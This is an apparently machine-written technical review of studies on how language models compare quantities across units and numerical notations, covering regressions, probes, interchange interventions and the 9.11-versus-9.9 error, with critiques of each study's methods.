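| Imperial length | inch, foot, yard, mile |
| Metric mass | mg, g, kg, tonne |
| Metric and imperial length | All eight length units |
| Metric and imperial mass | g, kg, ounce, pound |

Accuracy fell as the margin approached zero in every model they tested. The table gives figures from one of their control experiments, apparently on Qwen3-4B-Base, with the margins converted to ratios.

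| Larger quantity divided by smaller | Accuracy when the first is larger | Accuracy when the second is larger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.6 | 75% | 79% |
| 1.6 to 3.2 | 87% | 88% |
| 3.2 to 10 | 92% | 93% |
| 10 to 100 | 100% | 100% |

Even when one quantity was three to ten times the other, the model wrongly chose the smaller one in 7 to 8% of cases. Such mistakes should have been rare if it had converted both quantities with moderate precision.

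Accuracy was generally lower in settings that mixed metric and imperial units. Qwen3-4B-Base also tended to do better with "centimeter" than with "cm", and better when the question asked for the larger quantity instead of the smaller. The order of the quantities mattered less. When Sasaki and colleagues swapped them, the model still chose the same quantity in 94% of cases.

### Predicting the model's preference

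Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple regressions, which they call surrogate models, to find out which information drives a language model's answers. Each regression predicts the language model's preference from features of the question. This preference is the average log probability per token of the first answer minus that of the second. They fitted each regression on 20,000 questions and tested it on 5,000 new ones.

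Some regressions used exact values, such as the numeral difference of 1.96. Others used yes-or-no cues, such as whether the first numeral is more than ten times the second. The simplest cues recorded only which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. The table gives the R² for metric lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. Close pairs have a margin of at most 0.2 in either direction, so the larger length is at most 1.6 times the smaller.

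| Features | R², all pairs | R², close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| True margin | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Numeral difference and unit difference, exact | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Which numeral and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |
| Numeral and unit differences, as thresholds | 0.836 | 0.749 |

On close pairs, the yes-or-no cues explain about three quarters of the variation, and the true margin explains almost none of it. The unit cues combined with cues from the numerals' first digits or number of digits reached at most 0.186.

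Sasaki and colleagues conclude that a "bag of heuristics" describes the models better than conversion to a common scale. They count a cue as a heuristic if a rule that used it alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. For example, "choose the larger numeral" fails when comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m. The model is confident and right when the cues favor the same answer, but conflicting cues largely cancel out.

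### Why yes-or-no cues fit better

The exact differences contain more information than the cues, but they do far worse on close pairs. Four examples show why. The last column counts +1 when the first numeral or unit is larger, −1 when the second is larger and 0 when they are equal.

| Question | Numeral difference | Unit difference | Margin | Sum of signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 m or 1.2 m | +0.03 | 0 | +0.03 | +1 |
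| 1.2 m or 1.3 m | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | −1 |
| 130 cm or 1.2 m | +2.03 | −2 | +0.03 | 0 |
| 110 cm or 1.2 m | +1.96 | −2 | −0.04 | 0 |

A linear regression on the exact differences uses a weighted sum of them. With equal weights, the sum is proportional to the margin, which is tiny for every close pair, so the regression predicts near-indifference in all four rows. Unequal weights only add an amount proportional to the unit difference. A regression on the signs ignores the sizes of the differences, so a numeral difference of 0.03 counts as much as one of 2.03. It can therefore predict a clear preference in the first two rows and indifference in the last two.

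The example also suggests a less striking explanation of the result. If the test questions include same-unit pairs, as in another experiment in the study, much of the variation on close pairs could come from the difference between same-unit and mixed-unit pairs. A model that compares plain numbers confidently but becomes less certain whenever it has to convert units would produce the same difference.

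Two other results fit this reading. A regression that used only which numeral is larger had an R² of −0.195 on close pairs, which is worse than always predicting the average, so the model doesn't simply favour the larger numeral when numeral and unit conflict. With all eight length units included, fewer pairs should share a unit, and the R² on close pairs fell to 0.303 for the thresholds and −0.060 for the signs. That drop could also have occurred because a metre is only 9% longer than a yard and the sign cue doesn't distinguish this from a larger difference. Fitting the regressions only to pairs with different units would show how well the cues predict preferences when the cues conflict.

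The figure of 0.022 also understates the role of the true margin, because a straight line can't represent a sudden switch at zero. Sasaki and colleagues repeated the analysis with small neural networks instead of linear regressions. On close pairs, the R² was 0.356 for the margin alone and 0.359 for the two lengths on a common scale. The exact numeral and unit differences reached 0.736, since a neural network can learn its own thresholds.

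The gap between 0.359 and 0.736 is the stronger evidence. After conversion to metres, "1.3 m or 1.2 m" and "130 cm or 1.2 m" are the same question, so any function of the converted lengths alone would give the same preference for both. The model's preference must therefore depend on how the lengths are written as well as on how long they are. This means the model isn't converting the lengths exactly and comparing only the results, though it may be converting them noisily or incompletely.

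### Testing the accounts by intervention

Sasaki and colleagues used DAS to compare the accounts inside the model. For example, if the original question is "110 cm or 1.2 m", they take the numeral difference (2.18) from a question such as "300 m or 2 m" and the unit difference (−2) from "4 cm or 7 m". The sum is 0.18, so the model should now choose the first quantity.

They ran similar searches for three other sets of variables. The table gives the IIA at the last token of the second unit, averaged over three layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, where chance is 0.5. All four searches used the same pairs of original questions and predicted answers.

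| Variables | IIA |
|---|---|
| Numeral difference and unit difference | 0.891 |
| Both quantities on a common scale | 0.808 |
| Numeral difference and the two separate units | 0.805 |
| Two separate numerals and two separate units | 0.777 |

The numeral and unit differences also worked best in the other models and unit settings. IIA was close to chance with random rotations or when the two subspaces were swapped.

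In the main experiments, the subspaces for the variables together took up 1,024 of the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B's residual stream, whereas the comparison of plain numbers in Qwen2.5-7B needed only two dimensions. Reducing the total to 256 dimensions didn't change which account scored highest. But subspaces of this size can hold a lot of information besides the intended variable. The common-scale account also scored far above chance, so the model may represent the quantities in both ways.

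The intervention supports only part of the heuristics account. Sasaki and colleagues calculated the predicted answers by adding the exact numeral and unit differences, which gives the correct answer for every pair. The result is therefore evidence that the model compares numerals and units separately, but the evidence that it combines them using crude cues comes from the regressions.

Sasaki and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't identify a unique mechanism or rule out exact computation, which might exist alongside heuristics in the same model. Neurons that compare numbers only within a limited range, like those in Qwen2.5-7B, could supply the thresholded cues, but nobody has looked for them in questions with units.

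A model that reasons in writing can avoid the problem. Given 4.597 cm and 46.431 mm, Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 converted the first length to 45.97 mm and then compared 45.97 with 46.431. Given 53.358 cm and 0.047 mm, it also converted the first length, and added that 0.047 mm was a tiny fraction of a millimetre.

### Numbers in different notations

Converting between notations causes similar errors, even without units. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner asked language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They report that the models compare numbers in the same notation with 100% accuracy, so the mixed notation must cause the errors.

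They trained their probes on seven open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A single probe predicted the logarithm of each number in both notations, with an R² above 0.998. In Mistral 7B, half of its predictions were within about 2.3% of the true number. A second probe predicted which number was larger from the activation at the end of the question. The table compares its accuracy with that of the models' own answers.

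| Model | Model's answers | Probe for the larger number |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.2% | Not possible |

GPT-4.1, a now outdated OpenAI model, did much better than the small models but still made mistakes at all ratios, especially when the numbers were close.

The magnitude probe's success doesn't show that the model itself puts both notations on one scale. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals reached an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation reached 0.34 on decimals. One direction does work for both notations, but a probe learns it only when trained on both.

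### What the gap between probes and answers means

The paper's title suggests that the models know the answer but can't express it. The table alone is weak evidence for this, because the probes were trained on 8,000 labelled examples, while the models saw one solved example. Yuchi and colleagues also left that example out of the prompt when they recorded activations for the probes, so the probes' accuracy describes different activations from the ones that led to the models' answers.

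Fine-tuning the models on the same data makes it fairer to compare their answers with the probes. It raised the average accuracy of the seven models' answers from 57.3% to 91.6%, while the probes on the original models averaged 96.4%. The gap shrank from 39 percentage points to 5. The models may have already compared the values and only had to learn to use the result, or training may have taught them to compare the values. The probe results fit the first explanation, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

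Some of the original errors came from copying the position of the answer in the solved example. Llama 2 always chose the number in that position, and switched position when the researchers switched the example. (The paper's explanation of the original errors puts the example's answer second, but the printed prompt has it first.) More examples with alternating positions largely removed this bias in Llama 2 and Mistral. Close values also caused errors that the bias can't explain. When the numbers were within about 7% of each other, the small models stayed near chance even with five examples, while GPT-4.1 and its smaller version were right 75 to 85% of the time.

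Yuchi and colleagues then tested whether a better internal comparison leads to better answers. They attached the probe to a layer about 90% of the way through the model and trained both together:

total loss = loss on the answer + 0.02 × loss of the probe

Average accuracy rose from 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning to 94.8%. About half of this gain came from one model, a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its R1 model. This Qwen model improved from 84.1% to 95.2%. Llama 3.1 fell from 96.4% to 95.8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

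Yuchi and colleagues interpret the gain as evidence that better knowledge causes better answers. But the probe's loss, like the answer, depends on which number is larger, so it gives the model a second training signal for the same task. This could improve the answers even if the original comparison had never been the problem. A more direct test would leave the weights unchanged, change the activation along the probe's direction while the model answers, and check whether the model then names the other number. They list the lack of such an intervention among their limitations.

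Cacioli found another case in which models represent magnitudes but don't use them. Llama 3 8B and Mistral both arranged temporal and spatial quantities on a logarithmic scale as clearly as they did numbers, but compared those quantities no better than chance. Cacioli concludes that such a scale is necessary but not sufficient for comparison. The results support the claim that it isn't sufficient, but they don't test whether it is necessary.

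The format of the answer may also explain part of this failure. In Cacioli's experiment, Mistral couldn't reliably answer even "Which is larger, 47 or 83?", although Yuchi and colleagues report perfect accuracy on numbers in the same notation. Cacioli used a chat-tuned version of Mistral and asked for the label A or B, while Yuchi and colleagues used the base model and asked for the number. A model that compares the numbers correctly must still match the larger one to its label, and an error in that step looks the same as a failure to compare.

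### Why 9.11 can seem larger than 9.9

The order of two numbers written with a point depends on what they represent. The decimal 9.9 is larger than 9.11 because it equals 9.90, but software version or chapter 9.11 comes after 9.9. A model that treats the digits after the point as a whole number would compare 11 with 9 and choose 9.11 as the larger decimal.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) still lists this error among the frequent failures of state-of-the-art models, but the work it cites for this is from 2024. Ni attributes the error to an encoding of decimals that doesn't preserve their order. The model might instead encode both values correctly and go wrong when it compares them or produces the answer.

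Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, tried to trace the error inside Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrongly chose 9.11 over 9.8 in a question-and-answer format but was right in a simpler format. If the format alone can change the answer, the encoding of the two numbers can't be the whole explanation, unless the format changes that encoding as well. Sandoval also tested four other pairs:

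| Pair | Answer in the question-and-answer format |
|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | Wrong |
| 8.7 and 8.12 | Right |
| 7.85 and 7.9 | Right |
| 3.4 and 3.25 | Right |
| 10.9 and 10.11 | Wrong |

A model that always compared the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers would get all five pairs wrong, but Llama failed only on the two that contain ".11". These results are evidence against a general whole-number rule, though five pairs are too few to show that ".11" itself matters.

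Sandoval reports correcting the answer for the first pair by replacing the output of attention in layer 10 with the output from the format that worked. The same patch in layer 9 or 11 did not correct it. Patching any eight of layer 10's 16 even-numbered heads was enough, but patching seven never was, and patching odd-numbered heads never helped. The repair failed for 10.9 and 10.11.

There are good reasons to doubt this mechanism. Heads are numbered arbitrarily, so training should not give even-numbered heads a different job, and a perfect split suggests an error in the procedure. The paper's main text says that the question-and-answer format always fails, but its appendix prints a prompt in that format as the one that always works. The paper also reports error rates such as 95% for other models from ten runs each, though ten runs can only give multiples of 10%. The 1,000 successful repairs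 are far weaker evidence than they seem, because the model always chose its most likely next token, so repeating the same prompt should give the same answer every time.
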